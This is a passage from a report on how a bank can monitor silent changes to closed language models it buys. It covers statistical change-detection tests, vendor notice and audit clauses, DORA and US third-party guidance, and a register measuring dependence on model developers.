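| Weakness | A reseller that recognises the questions can send them to the real model | Often misses a switch to the previous release of the same model |

Only KBF suits a closed model, because API-TAIL's calculation requires the model's weights. The bank could use API-TAIL if it kept an open-weight model in reserve and paid another company to host it. When the researchers varied the system prompt and temperature, KBF raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while Model Equality Testing raised 29.

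Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 resold services, six of which sold Claude models. A flag shows only that a service's answers don't match the official ones, so they don't accuse the resellers of fraud. A bank that buys from a large cloud provider under contract has less reason to suspect deliberate substitution, but it could still open a small account with the developer and use KBF to check whether both services give the same answers.

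### What the tests cannot settle

When a statistical test raises an alarm, the bank knows that the outputs have changed, but not why or whether customers will notice. New hardware, a security fix or a cheaper model can each set off the same alarm. The bank therefore also needs the regression set to check whether the change affected its work.

A test can find no difference even though the model has changed. For example, a new safeguard against hacking requests won't affect the reply to the prompt "x". B3IT and log-probability tracking check only the first token of a reply, so they could miss a change that shortens long replies. They also miss intermittent faults. At Bedrock's peak rate of misrouting, there would have been less than a 3% chance that any of a day's 15 B3IT requests was misrouted. A vendor that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with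 the old model, though it would risk its reputation.

Services can also ignore or restrict the controls that a test depends on. Mei and colleagues found that six of the 36 services they probed ignored the temperature setting. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which made one-token monitoring there impossible.

The hardest problem in detecting changes to a closed model is the lack of an independent reference. A firm that buys directly from the developer can compare the model only with its own earlier samples. If it collected those samples during a fault like the one in August 2025, the repair will look like a new fault. The firm should spread the collection over at least a week, run the regression set in the same week and keep the raw replies, because it cannot recreate the baseline later.

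### A schedule for the customer-service agent

The schedule below would suit the refund agent. The checks that take the least work run most often, and only the monthly one requires staff to read transcripts.

| How often | Check | What counts as an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply | Log the model name, refusals, tool calls and reply length. Scan for characters from unexpected alphabets | A model the bank has not approved, or twice the usual daily number of refusals |
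| Daily | Five near-tie inputs, three samples each, if the service has near-ties | A gap larger than any in the first 30 days, two days running |
| Weekly | The regression set, compared question by question | More answers turning wrong than chance would produce 1% of the time |
| Weekly | 300 runs of ambiguous complaints, comparing the agent's choice of tool | A shift that chance would produce less than 1% of the time |
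| Monthly | Staff grading of a random sample of live conversations. KBF on the cloud service and the developer's own | An error rate clearly above last month's, or a failed match |

At a 1% threshold, each weekly test will raise a false alarm about once every two years, which staff can tolerate. The scan for odd characters is crude, but it covers all 10,000 conversations a day, costs almost nothing, and could have caught the Thai and Chinese text that appeared in 2025.

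The bank should also decide in advance which events require it to validate the agent again, and how thoroughly. Otherwise the product team will be tempted to explain each alarm away.

| Trigger | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| The bank moves to a new snapshot, or the vendor announces a change | Repeats the full validation, including the attacks on its own system, before customers use the new version |
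| The regression set gets worse | Requires staff approval for every refund until it finds the cause, then repeats the full validation |
| A statistical test raises a confirmed alarm but the regression set is steady | Asks the vendor what changed and reruns the attacks that came closest to succeeding |
| An unapproved model answers customers | Blocks that route and treats the model as a new one |
| The bank changes the system prompt, a tool or a filter | Reruns the regression set and the affected attack scenarios |
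| A year passes without any of these | Repeats the full validation anyway |

The bank reruns the attacks after a statistical alarm because a model can keep quoting fees correctly and still become easier to fool. The notice the vendor must give before changing or retiring a snapshot depends on the contract, so the bank can't count on having weeks to prepare.

When an alarm sounds, staff should first check the bank's own change log, since an edited prompt or a new fee schedule is a common cause and easy to rule out. They can then replay the failing cases with the frozen prompt, try the same cases on the developer's own service, and send the vendor the dates, model name and examples. If the vendor replies that it only moved the model to new hardware, the bank should still take a new reference sample once the regression set has passed. Otherwise the daily test will keep raising the same alarm,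 which could hide the next change.

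## Contract terms: change notice, information and audit

A vendor must explain a confirmed alarm only if the contract requires it to. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers for an explanation and got none, but they had no contract entitling them to one. A deploying firm can ask for such a contract, although most firms have to start from the vendor's standard terms.

### What vendors promise every customer

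The most specific standard promises concern retirement, when a model stops being available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. Yet on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. GPT-4.1 is not a preview or an obvious specialised variant, and OpenAI's retirement page gives no reason for the shorter notice.

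Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Its 2025 announcements gave 62 to 189 days, but its five dated notices in 2026 gave only 60 to 62. The latest, on 23 November, set the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5 for 22 January 2027. A bank using that model would have to validate a replacement over Christmas, when many banks freeze changes to their systems. Anthropic emails only customers who use its own API, so anyone buying through a cloud provider has to look up the date.

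Cloud providers set their own notice periods. AWS gives either six months' or 45 days' notice for models launched on Amazon Bedrock since 7 September 2026, and each model's card states which applies, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers earlier models. Microsoft promised at least 60 days in its April 2026 documentation for OpenAI models on Azure. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, gives 14 days in its *Model Support Policy*.

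| Seller and date of policy | Earliest retirement | Notice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | None stated | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | Shorter for safety or compliance reasons |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | About a year after launch, marked "tentative" | 60 days | Covers publicly released models |
| AWS, models launched from 7 September 2026 | Date on the model's card, where given | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | The buyer has to check each card |
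| AWS, earlier models | 12 months after launch on Bedrock | 6 months | The price may rise after the first 3 months |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | 365 days after launch; 90–120 days for previews | 60 days | Covers generally available models |
| Google Cloud, Gemini models, 2025 | About a year after release | Retirement date listed with the release date | Covers stable versions |
| DigitalOcean, 2026 | None stated | 14 days | The model leaves the control panel a week before retirement |

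A bank can therefore get longer notice for the same model by choosing where to buy it. Under these policies, OpenAI gives longer notice for its models than Microsoft does, while Amazon may give longer notice for Claude models than Anthropic does.

The vendor can change the model retirement policy on its website, so the bank should attach a dated copy to the contract and make it binding. The bank can also automate part of the checking for retirements, because OpenAI's API lists the shutdown date of each model that has one, and a short program can read those dates every morning.

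Vendors retire tools as well as models. OpenAI gave about six months' notice that its Evals service, which customers used to store and grade tests, would close on 30 November 2026. A bank should keep its own copies of its test cases and results, or it could lose the evidence for its validation when the vendor discontinues a product.

Most of an ordinary customer's other information rights come from privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor that processes personal data for a customer must report a data breach without undue delay, give notice of new subcontractors that handle the data, and allow audits. Vendors usually offer a SOC 2 report before agreeing to an audit. These rights concern personal data, so they don't help a bank find out why its agent has started to misquote fees.

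Standard terms also limit what a customer can recover. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms capped most damages at about a year's fees. If the bank pays $400,000 a year for its model and a fault causes $2 million in wrong refunds, the bank could recover at most $400,000, and only after proving that the vendor broke the contract.

### Clauses worth asking for

The customer-service bank needs promises it can check. A clause such as "The vendor will use reasonable efforts to maintain model quality" is nearly worthless, because nobody can show that the vendor has broken it. The draft wording below is a starting point for the bank's lawyers.

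| Clause | What it gives the bank | How a vendor could comply in form only | Wording that can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot and minimum life | Test results that stay valid long enough to use | Keeps the weights but changes the filters or raises the price | "The vendor will serve [model] with the same weights, precision, filters and defaults, at the same price, until [date]" |
| Notice of material change | Time to retest before customers meet the change | Adds a line to a changelog on the day | "The vendor will email [address] before each event in Schedule 1, by the deadline given there" |
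| Incident notice | A chance to find and repay affected customers | Counts only data breaches and outages as incidents | "Within 24 hours of opening a ticket for wrong or misrouted outputs that affect over 0.1% of the model's requests in any hour" |
| Test evidence on request | The failure counts behind the system card | Sends the public card again | "Within 10 working days: the cases, failures, settings and grading method for each test in Schedule 2, and a list of those the vendor did not run" |
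| Permission to test | Protection against suspension | Allows tests but withdraws settings they need | "Tests of the kinds in Schedule 3 from account [number] are not a breach. The vendor will call [name] before suspending any account" |
| Audit | Evidence on matters the bank can't see from outside | Hands over a SOC 2 report and calls it the audit | "Once a year and after any incident notice, the bank's auditor may examine the records in Schedule 4 on 30 days' notice" |
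| Subcontractors | Knowledge of who runs the model and who sees the data | Lists names without tasks | "The name, country and task of every company that hosts the model or can read the bank's conversations, with 30 days' notice of additions" |
| Access for regulators | The means to answer an examiner | Promises to "comply with applicable law" | "The vendor will give the bank's supervisor any record that the bank may see, by the supervisor's deadline" |
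| Termination | A penalty for breaking the other clauses | Lets the bank leave but keeps its prepaid fees | "If the vendor misses a notice, the bank may leave within 90 days, with a refund of unused fees and up to six months' continued service" |

The bank can check a price or a date itself, but it can't see whether the model's weights have stayed the same. When the parties sign, the vendor could record a hash, a short code computed from the weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different hash, so an auditor could later compute it again from the model in service and compare the two. The weights would stay secret because nobody can reconstruct them from the hash.

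An incident clause can be useless if the notice period starts at the wrong point. A vendor that promises notice within 24 hours of "confirming" a fault may not confirm it for weeks. It is better to start the period when a ticket is opened, because that leaves a dated record. The 0.1% threshold would have covered the misrouting of Claude requests on Amazon Bedrock in 2025, which peaked at 0.18%.

Permission to test is of little use if the vendor removes the controls the test needs. Anthropic dropped the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Earlier versions reject any value but the default for Claude 4.7 and later models. B3IT, the near-tie test, needs a temperature close to zero, so it can't run as designed on those models through Anthropic's API. A bank that relies on a setting for monitoring should name that setting in the contract.

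When a firm buys a finished agent that the vendor runs, Mayer Brown suggests that the contract may make the vendor liable only for material breaches of the agent's limits, as long as the vendor still reports every action outside them. Under such a term, if a bank's agent gave one customer an unauthorised $5 credit, the bank would have no claim for damages but would learn that the agent could do it. If the bank received 400 such reports in a month, it would know to tighten the limits.

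The customer-service bank's contract is with the cloud provider, but the developer makes many of the changes and may not tell the provider about them. The bank should therefore ask the provider to obtain the same notices from the developer and forward them within two working days.

### Defining a material change

If the contract doesn't define "material", the word means whatever the vendor thinks customers would care about. Schedule 1 should instead list events that leave a record or that the bank can measure.

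| Event | When notice is due | How the bank can check |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or further training under the same name | 30 days before | Statistical tests; the hash, through an auditor |
| Weights stored with fewer digits | 30 days before | Statistical tests; deployment records, through an auditor |
| A new filter, hidden instruction or default setting | 30 days before, or the same day for an urgent security fix | Refusal counts and the regression set |
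| Another model answers more than 0.1% of the bank's requests in a day | The same day | The model name logged with each reply |
| Removal of a request setting or of reported probabilities | Six months before | The request fails |
| A new hosting company or country | 30 days before | The subcontractor list |
| More regression answers turn wrong than chance would produce 1% of the time, and a second run on new questions confirms it | An explanation within five working days of the bank's report | The bank's own results |

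The last event matters most, because it covers changes that nobody thought to list and changes the vendor hasn't noticed. For this event, the bank should rely on its direct test with the frozen prompt, so that the vendor can't blame the bank's software.

Vendors have two reasonable objections to such a list. The first is that a large service changes constantly, and a customer who gets 50 notices a week will stop reading them. The bank can meet this objection by accepting a monthly log of like-for-like hardware replacements instead of a notice for each one. The second is that advance notice of a new security filter could help attackers prepare. For urgent fixes, the vendor could announce a filter change the same day and describe it a month later, so the bank would still know to rerun its tests.

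### Who can negotiate

Every customer gets the retirement policy and, where privacy law applies, rights over personal data. Large customers can sometimes buy additional terms. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a model running on dedicated capacity after its shutdown date, and directs them to its sales team. According to AWS, requests to a retired model on Bedrock fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have long offered regulated financial firms addenda to their cloud contracts that cover audits and access for supervisors. A general cloud addendum may not cover a preview or another company's model, so a bank should check that it extends to the model it is buying.

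Even large banks can fail to get audit rights, test results or performance data from dominant suppliers, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026). The report argues that these banks can't credibly threaten to leave. The association wrote it with three other trade groups after a private roundtable that included JPMorgan Chase, Capital One and Anthropic. These groups represent banks and financial technology firms that want lighter supervision, so they have reason to stress how little their members can do.

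Their argument about threats to leave is stronger for cloud hosting than for language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models of similar quality, so a bank that has already run its 500 fee questions on a rival's model can credibly threaten to switch. The bank is more likely to win a lower price than an audit right, though, because all three developers have the same reasons to keep auditors out.

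A small insurer can still choose the vendor with the longest notice period, avoid long prepaid commitments and ask first for the promises that cost the vendor least. An email address for change notices costs almost nothing, whereas an audit by every customer would be expensive and disruptive. If the vendor refuses a clause, the insurer should record the refusal and the control that will make up for it. For example, a firm that can't get notice of changes could run its regression set daily instead of weekly.

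### What DORA requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made many of these clauses compulsory for banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. The duty to include them falls on the financial firm, so a bank can truthfully tell a vendor that it is not allowed to sign without them.

Article 28 leaves the bank fully responsible for what it outsources. The bank must be able to end a contract if the vendor commits a significant breach, if changes could affect the service, if the vendor shows weaknesses in managing its technology risks, or if the contract prevents a supervisor from overseeing the bank effectively. The bank must also decide in advance, based on risk, how often to audit and what to cover. For critical or important functions, it needs a sufficiently tested exit plan. Article 29 requires the bank to consider, before signing, whether the vendor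 would be hard to replace and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor.

Article 30 requires every contract to include a description of the service, the countries where the vendor provides it and processes data, advance notice if those countries will change, help during incidents, return of the bank's data, cooperation with supervisors, and notice periods for termination. Contracts for critical or important functions must add precise performance targets, notice of any development that might materially affect the service, participation in the bank's advanced penetration tests, and a transition period when the bank leaves. These contracts must also give the bank, its appointed auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit.

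The strongest rights therefore depend on whether the bank classifies the function as critical or important. A function qualifies if its disruption would materially harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. The bank might argue that its refund agent does not qualify because staff could take over, but it would have to show how they would handle 10,000 conversations a day.

The "unrestricted" audit right is also limited, because the parties can agree on alternative levels of assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights. That is fair when an inspector might see another bank's data, but a vendor could use the provision to replace most of an audit with a report and a conference call. The contract should specify which records fall under the exception and what the bank will get instead.

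A supplementary regulation, 2024/1773, lets banks use substitutes for individual audits. They may run pooled audits, in which several customers examine the same vendor together. If 30 banks split a $600,000 audit equally, each would pay $20,000. Banks may also use certificates and the vendor's own audit reports, but for critical or important functions they may not rely solely on these over time. They must check that the documents cover the systems they use, and must keep the right to ask for a wider scope and to do their own audit.

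A second regulation, 2025/532, covers subcontractors that support critical or important functions. The vendor must notify the bank of material changes to its subcontracting arrangements, and the bank can object and, in some cases, end the contract. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's roundtable thought DORA too prescriptive, especially about subcontractors, but those are the rules relevant to the customer-service bank's model developer.

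The EU's financial supervisors also oversee some vendors directly. In November 2025 they named 19 critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The US guidance and its proposed replacement

US bank supervisors recommend contract terms but don't require them. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) covers 17 contract topics. The agencies write that contracts generally provide for periodic independent audits of the vendor and its relevant subcontractors, and may reserve the bank's right to carry out its own. They also cover consent to subcontractors, examination by regulators, and the right to end the contract without penalty if a regulator orders it. Their examples of changes that call for notice include mergers and new key staff but not a new version of a model, so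 the bank should add that to the contract.

A bank with little negotiating power should work out what risks a weaker contract leaves and whether it can accept them. It might use another supplier, do the work itself or join other banks to negotiate.

On 11 September 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed to replace this guidance. They have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 text stays in effect until they adopt a final version, so a bank negotiating now can still cite it.

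The proposal drops the list of contract topics. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that no contract terms would be generally expected, and that an examiner could not criticise a bank merely because a favoured term was missing. The bank would oversee subcontractors through its direct vendor and would not be presumed to oversee them itself. A second National Law Review article (2026) says the agencies expect some risk to remain, including where a bank lacks negotiating leverage, and accept this if it fits the bank's stated risk appetite.

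The agencies have good reasons for the change. They think banks and examiners turned the 2023 examples into a checklist and applied it to low-risk suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds that the agencies think the old text discouraged deals with newer companies. A bank that spends less time on its office-cleaning contract has more time for its model vendor. The proposal is also more realistic about bargaining power, since a community bank will not win the right to audit Google even if an examiner insists on it.

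The main argument against the proposal is that the existing detailed text helps banks negotiate. Roundtable participants told the Consumer Bankers Association in May that pointing vendors to specific provisions gave them leverage, including with AI companies, and that they feared losing it. If the agencies state that a bank may accept the risk when it has no leverage, a vendor can quote that statement to the bank. The association had asked the agencies to keep the detail and to stop criticising banks for failing to get information that vendors won't sell. The proposal largely grants the second request but not the first, which would ease banks' dealings with examiners but weaken their position with vendors.

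Two other features of the proposal suit closed models badly. The customer-service bank reaches its model through a cloud provider, so the developer may count as a subcontractor that the bank need not oversee directly. The proposal also reserves heightened oversight for relationships in which a disruption, attack or other unusual event could, and is reasonably likely to, do serious harm. Language models misquote fees in ordinary operation, so a bank could arguably class the vendor as lower risk even if the bank's agent misinformed 50 customers a day. The bank would still have to obey consumer law, and the agencies say they could act on violations.

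The proposal still gives banks one useful argument. The agencies say that if a vendor won't provide information the bank reasonably needs, other sources may not be enough to bring the relationship within the bank's risk appetite. The bank can show the vendor that passage and explain that a refusal may end the deal. It can also write the passage into its policy, so the product team can't treat every refusal as a risk to accept. Whoever accepts such a risk should sign for it by name and set a date for asking the vendor again.

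The agencies are stricter with core processors, the companies that run small banks' basic account systems, than with other suppliers. In a companion statement, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC said they would weigh transparency and contract features when deciding how closely to examine these companies. The Consumer Bankers Association wants regulators to consider putting similar pressure on AI developers. It suggests that banks report vendors who refuse reasonable requests, and that the agencies use those reports to decide whom to examine under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them inspect some of banks' suppliers. It concedes that the agencies have too few examiners and that it isn't clear which technology companies the law covers.

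Shared certification is another possibility. The FDIC wants to create a standards body to certify bank vendors, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Under the plan outlined in *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), the body would certify the reusable parts of a vendor review, including reviews of particular models, and each bank would judge its own use. That could save 4,000 banks from each asking one developer the same security questions.

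### Whether anyone uses audit rights

European banks and insurers have used their audit rights to audit large cloud providers together through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, helped start in 2017. Google and Amazon have both announced completed audits by the group. The findings go to the participating firms, so outsiders can see that the audits took place but not what they found or whether they changed anything.

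The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that when examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon site in Virginia that April, Amazon let them read some documents on its own laptops but not take anything away. Article 30 of DORA, which came later, includes a right to copy relevant documents on site if they are critical to the vendor's operations.

There appears to be no public account of a bank using a contractual right to audit a frontier model developer. The closest examples are METR's reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI, which needed the developers' consent. A customer with an audit right would not need an invitation, but it would probably have to keep what it learned confidential.

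Four kinds of record at a developer would repay a bank's attention:

- Change records show when engineers altered the model, its filters or its servers.
- Test logs include the runs that the developer left out of its system card.
- Incident files show when staff first knew of a fault and when they told customers.
- Data-handling records show who opened the bank's stored conversations, whether deletion worked and whether any of the text went into training.

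The auditor should run two checks. For the first, it could take ten dates when the bank's alarms went off and ask for every change the developer made in the surrounding week, which may explain the alarms. For the second, it could pick ten changes from the developer's records that met the contract's definition and check whether the bank received notice of each. This can reveal changes that the bank's tests missed and the vendor never mentioned. The auditor should choose the dates and changes itself, because a vendor that picks the sample can leave out changes that reflect badly on it.

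Suppose the auditor finds that the developer loosened a filter on 12 November, with all the required approvals. That may explain an alarm the next morning, but the bank would still have to test whether the agent now pays more refunds that customers aren't owed. To do so, it would have to run its refund scenarios against the new filter and count the payments in the ledger.

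## Recording and measuring dependence on one provider

Contract terms and audits deal with one supplier at a time. A bank can negotiate with three suppliers and not notice that two of them run on the same developer's model, so one outage or bad update would affect both. To spot such overlaps, the bank needs a concentration register, a maintained record of which functions depend on which model developers and how hard each developer would be to replace.

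### The register, field by field

Each row covers one function's use of one model. The customer-service agent needs at least two rows if the bank talks to customers with one model and grades the conversations with another. If the agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, its main row might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the refund agent | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Answers fee questions and refunds up to $200 | Naming the product instead of the work it does |
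| Importance | 5 out of 5 | Letting the product team choose the score |
| Contract party | The cloud provider, by its full legal name | Writing a brand that several companies share |
| Model developer after look-through | OpenAI | Copying the contract party |
| Snapshot | The exact model name that the agent requests | Writing "GPT" |
| Hosting cloud | The same cloud provider | Leaving this blank when the supplier is a software company |
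| Country | United States, for both the servers and the developer | Recording only where the servers are |
| Data held | Conversations, for 30 days | Forgetting test cases stored with the vendor |
| Fallback | Staff, who can handle 1,500 conversations a day | Writing "staff" without a number |
| Measured switching time | 9 hours, in September's test | Entering the 2 hours that the plan allows |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name | Naming a committee |
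| Last check | 1 December 2026 | Changing the date without checking anything |

The importance score needs the most judgement. The bank can ask what would happen if the function stopped for a day or gave wrong results for a day, and score the worse outcome. Spending is a poor substitute for this score because a coding assistant may use a model more than the rest of the bank combined, even though engineers can write code without it.

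A row also goes out of date quickly, because a supplier can change models between annual reviews. b-gowland's *Operational Dependency & Concentration Risk*, an online guide to AI controls, calls an outdated map worse than none because it creates false confidence.

### Tracing a product to its model developer

Look-through means tracing a purchased product to the developer of the model it uses. The list of subcontractors that the supplier keeps for privacy law is a good place to start, but it may include OpenAI without showing which product uses its models, and it can omit products that handle no personal data. The bank therefore has to ask the supplier which model the product uses, who runs that model, and whether the product would still work with another one. The bank should also ask whether a model the supplier calls its own is another company's model that the supplier may have trained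 further.

Many products never come up in such a conversation because nobody at the bank thinks of them as AI. b-gowland warns that organisations often undercount the models inside personnel, customer-records and document software. Expense claims can reveal other products, such as a $30 monthly subscription that a branch manager bought with a company card.

The bank can check some of the answers itself, for example by logging the model name if the product reports one with each reply. Asking the product which model it uses proves little, because the supplier can instruct the model to give any name.

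The developer and the host need separate fields because they can fail in different ways. If the cloud provider runs a copy of the developer's model on its own machines, an outage at the developer's own service might not affect the bank, but a flaw in the model would. The developer could also still retire the model. With an open-weight model, the developer can't take back copies that others have downloaded, so the bank depends more on whoever hosts the copy.

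Many firms have not looked this far into what they buy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published their latest survey of AI in the sector in October 2026. Wraight (2026) writes in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts for their most important third-party systems. A firm cannot complete its register from those assurances if they do not name the developer.

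### DORA's register of information and its equivalents

Article 28 of DORA already requires EU financial firms to maintain a similar register of information on all their contracts for technology services, and Implementing Regulation 2024/2956 prescribes the templates. A bank can reuse much of that register, but it will have to add several missing fields.

| Concentration register | Nearest entry in DORA's register | What the bank has to add |
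|---|---|---|
| Function and importance | The function, whether it is critical or important, and why | A finer scale than yes or no |
| Contract party | Legal name, identifier and parent company | Nothing |
| Model developer and hosting cloud | The supply-chain template | Companies behind less important functions, and developers that are not subcontractors |
| Snapshot | None | The model's exact name |
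| Country and data held | Countries of service, storage and processing; sensitivity of the data | The developer's country, if it is not in the supply chain |
| Fallback | Whether an exit plan exists; any alternative providers | Whether anyone has tested it |
| Measured switching time | One of four grades, from easily substitutable to not substitutable | A time, from a test |
| Owner | None | A name |
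| Last check | Dates of the last importance assessment and the last audit | The date of the last look-through |

The supply-chain template comes closest to showing which companies are behind a bank's direct supplier. The bank gives its direct supplier rank 1, that supplier's subcontractor rank 2, and so on. For a fraud-detection product, the software company might have rank 1, the model developer rank 2 and the developer's cloud provider rank 3. But the bank has to list only those subcontractors that effectively underpin a service for a critical or important function. The developer may also be missing if the cloud provider runs the model itself under a licence, because the bank could argue that the developer supplies no continuing service and is therefore not a subcontractor.

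The substitutability template covers services that support critical or important functions. For each service, the bank grades how hard the provider would be to replace, and records whether it could bring the work in-house and how losing the service would affect it. The bank can complete the template without trying a replacement. A manager who has never run the fee questions on a rival's model could rate the current one easily substitutable, and nothing in the register would show otherwise.

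The bank also has to choose a type of service from a fixed list that has no category for AI models. It would probably record the refund agent's model as a cloud service, so a supervisor looking for language models would have to search by company.

The bank can also depend on a model through a supplier that doesn't sell technology, such as a debt collector that uses a model to draft letters. In September 2026 the European Banking Authority issued guidelines covering these non-technology suppliers. According to The Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026), firms may merge their register of these suppliers with the register of technology suppliers that DORA requires. The simplest way for an EU bank to record the models used by both kinds of supplier would be to merge the registers and include a column for the model developer.

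In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to keep a register of outsourcing. In December 2024, UK regulators proposed that firms submit a yearly register of all material third-party arrangements, including those that are not outsourcing. Australia's CPS 230 standard, in effect since July 2025, requires banks, insurers and pension funds to keep a register of material service providers and send it to their supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, every year. They must also have a policy for risks from their providers' own suppliers, but the register lists the providers a firm relies on for critical operations, so it can easily omit a developer two contracts away. In the US, agencies propose not to presume that a bank oversees its vendors' subcontractors, so whether to trace its dependence through vendors to their subcontractors would be largely the bank's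 choice.

### Measures of concentration

Suppose the bank has scored six functions, with 20 points in total, and buys them from three suppliers:

| Supplier | Functions and scores | Share of points | Developer after look-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Refund agent 5, loan-document summaries 3 | 40% | A |
| Fraud software company | Fraud alerts 5, reports of suspicious payments 2 | 35% | A |
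| Office software company | Coding assistant 3, staff search 2 | 25% | B |

The simplest measure of dependence is the largest single share. Counted by contracted supplier, that share is 40%. But the first two suppliers both use developer A, so the share counted by underlying developer (after look-through) is 75%.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration in markets, includes all the shares. The bank squares each one and adds the results:

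H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is a supplier's or developer's share of the importance points. The index is 1 if one company has all the points, and 1/n if n companies have equal shares. Measured by contract, the bank's index is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. After look-through, it is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Merging two shares raises the index by twice their product, here 2 × 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.28.

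Dividing 1 by the index gives a number that is easier to explain to a board. The bank has the equivalent of about 2.9 equal suppliers by contract, but only 1.6 equal developers after look-through.

The importance scores are opinions, so the bank should check how much they affect the index. Cutting the refund agent's score from 5 to 3 would lower the index only from 0.625 to 0.60. Missing information can have a much larger effect. If the office software company refused to name its developer, the true index could be anywhere from 0.625, if the developer is a new one, to 1, if it is A. The bank should report that range instead of assuming the lower figure.

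The index is useful for comparing this year with last year, or for seeing how much a proposed purchase would change it, but no threshold separates safe values from dangerous ones. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 0.18, but a bank would need to use at least six developers equally to get below that, and few banks have any reason to use six.

A firm should measure replaceability separately, and a good measure is the share of critical functions without a tested fallback. Suppose a larger bank has 12 critical functions that use models. Nine have a written fallback, but staff have tested only five of those in the past year, and two of the five fall back to another model from the same developer. The share of functions without a fallback is 25% if the bank counts every written plan, but 75% if it counts only tested fallbacks that would survive the developer's failure.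 The bank should report the second figure and trace each fallback to its underlying developer, as it does for the main model.

### What the index leaves out

An index calculated by developer doesn't measure dependence on a shared cloud provider. If the office software company in the example also runs on the bank's cloud provider, the shares grouped by cloud are 65% and 35% and the index is 0.545, even though the two products use different developers. Cloud failures are common enough to justify this extra calculation. In October 2026 a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

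A small tool that can stop an important process causes a worse problem, because adding it lowers the index, which looks like an improvement. Suppose the bank buys a model from a third developer, C, to detect the language of each message before the refund agent sees it, and gives this tool a score of 1. The index falls from 0.625 to 0.57, even though the refund agent now has one more way to fail. Raising the tool's score to 5 doesn't fix this, because the index then falls further, to 0.44.

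For this reason the bank should also list what would stop if each company failed, and count a function under every company it needs:

| Company that fails | Functions that stop | Share of the original 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Refund agent, loan summaries, fraud alerts, reports of suspicious payments | 75% |
| Developer B | Coding assistant, staff search | 25% |
| Developer C | Refund agent | 25% |
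| The shared cloud | Refund agent, loan summaries, coding assistant, staff search | 65% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some functions appear more than once. The refund agent appears three times, which is a reason to test its fallback before the others.

A lower index doesn't always mean fewer failures. Suppose each developer's service is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. If two functions use the same developer, both are down together 1% of the time. If they use different developers, at least one is down about 2% of the time, but both are down together only 0.01% of the time. Whether using different developers is better depends on whether the bank can cope more easily with one function failing than with two failing at once.

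Developers may not fail independently. One export order could cut a foreign bank off from several American developers, although the index counts them separately. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), has described reliance on a few frontier models from the US and China as a risk for this reason, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Red-teaming competitions have shown that an attack that works on one developer's model often works on others.

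A bank may also lend to the companies it depends on, or to the data centres they rent. If such a company failed, the bank could lose a loan and a model at the same time. The Business Times' *ECB steps up scrutiny of European banks’ AI industry exposure* reports that at least one firm was mapping its exposure to AI companies in early 2026, and that a banker there found it complex because the links extended even to data centres' electricity suppliers. The firm was mapping financial exposure, but a bank's credit department and the owner of its concentration register still have good reason to compare their lists.

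### How concentrated financial firms are

OpenAI's lead among the world's 50 largest banks has shrunk, according to an analysis by the benchmarking company Evident, reported in Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*. A third of the banks' AI use cases relied on OpenAI's technology, down from half of them a year earlier, while Anthropic and Google were gaining ground. Evident's co-founder, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, called this natural diversification.

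The figure describes the 50 banks as a group. It would be the same whether every bank had spread its work over several developers or a few had moved everything from OpenAI to Anthropic. Individual banks would be less dependent only in the first case. Evident also counts a staff search tool the same as a fraud system.

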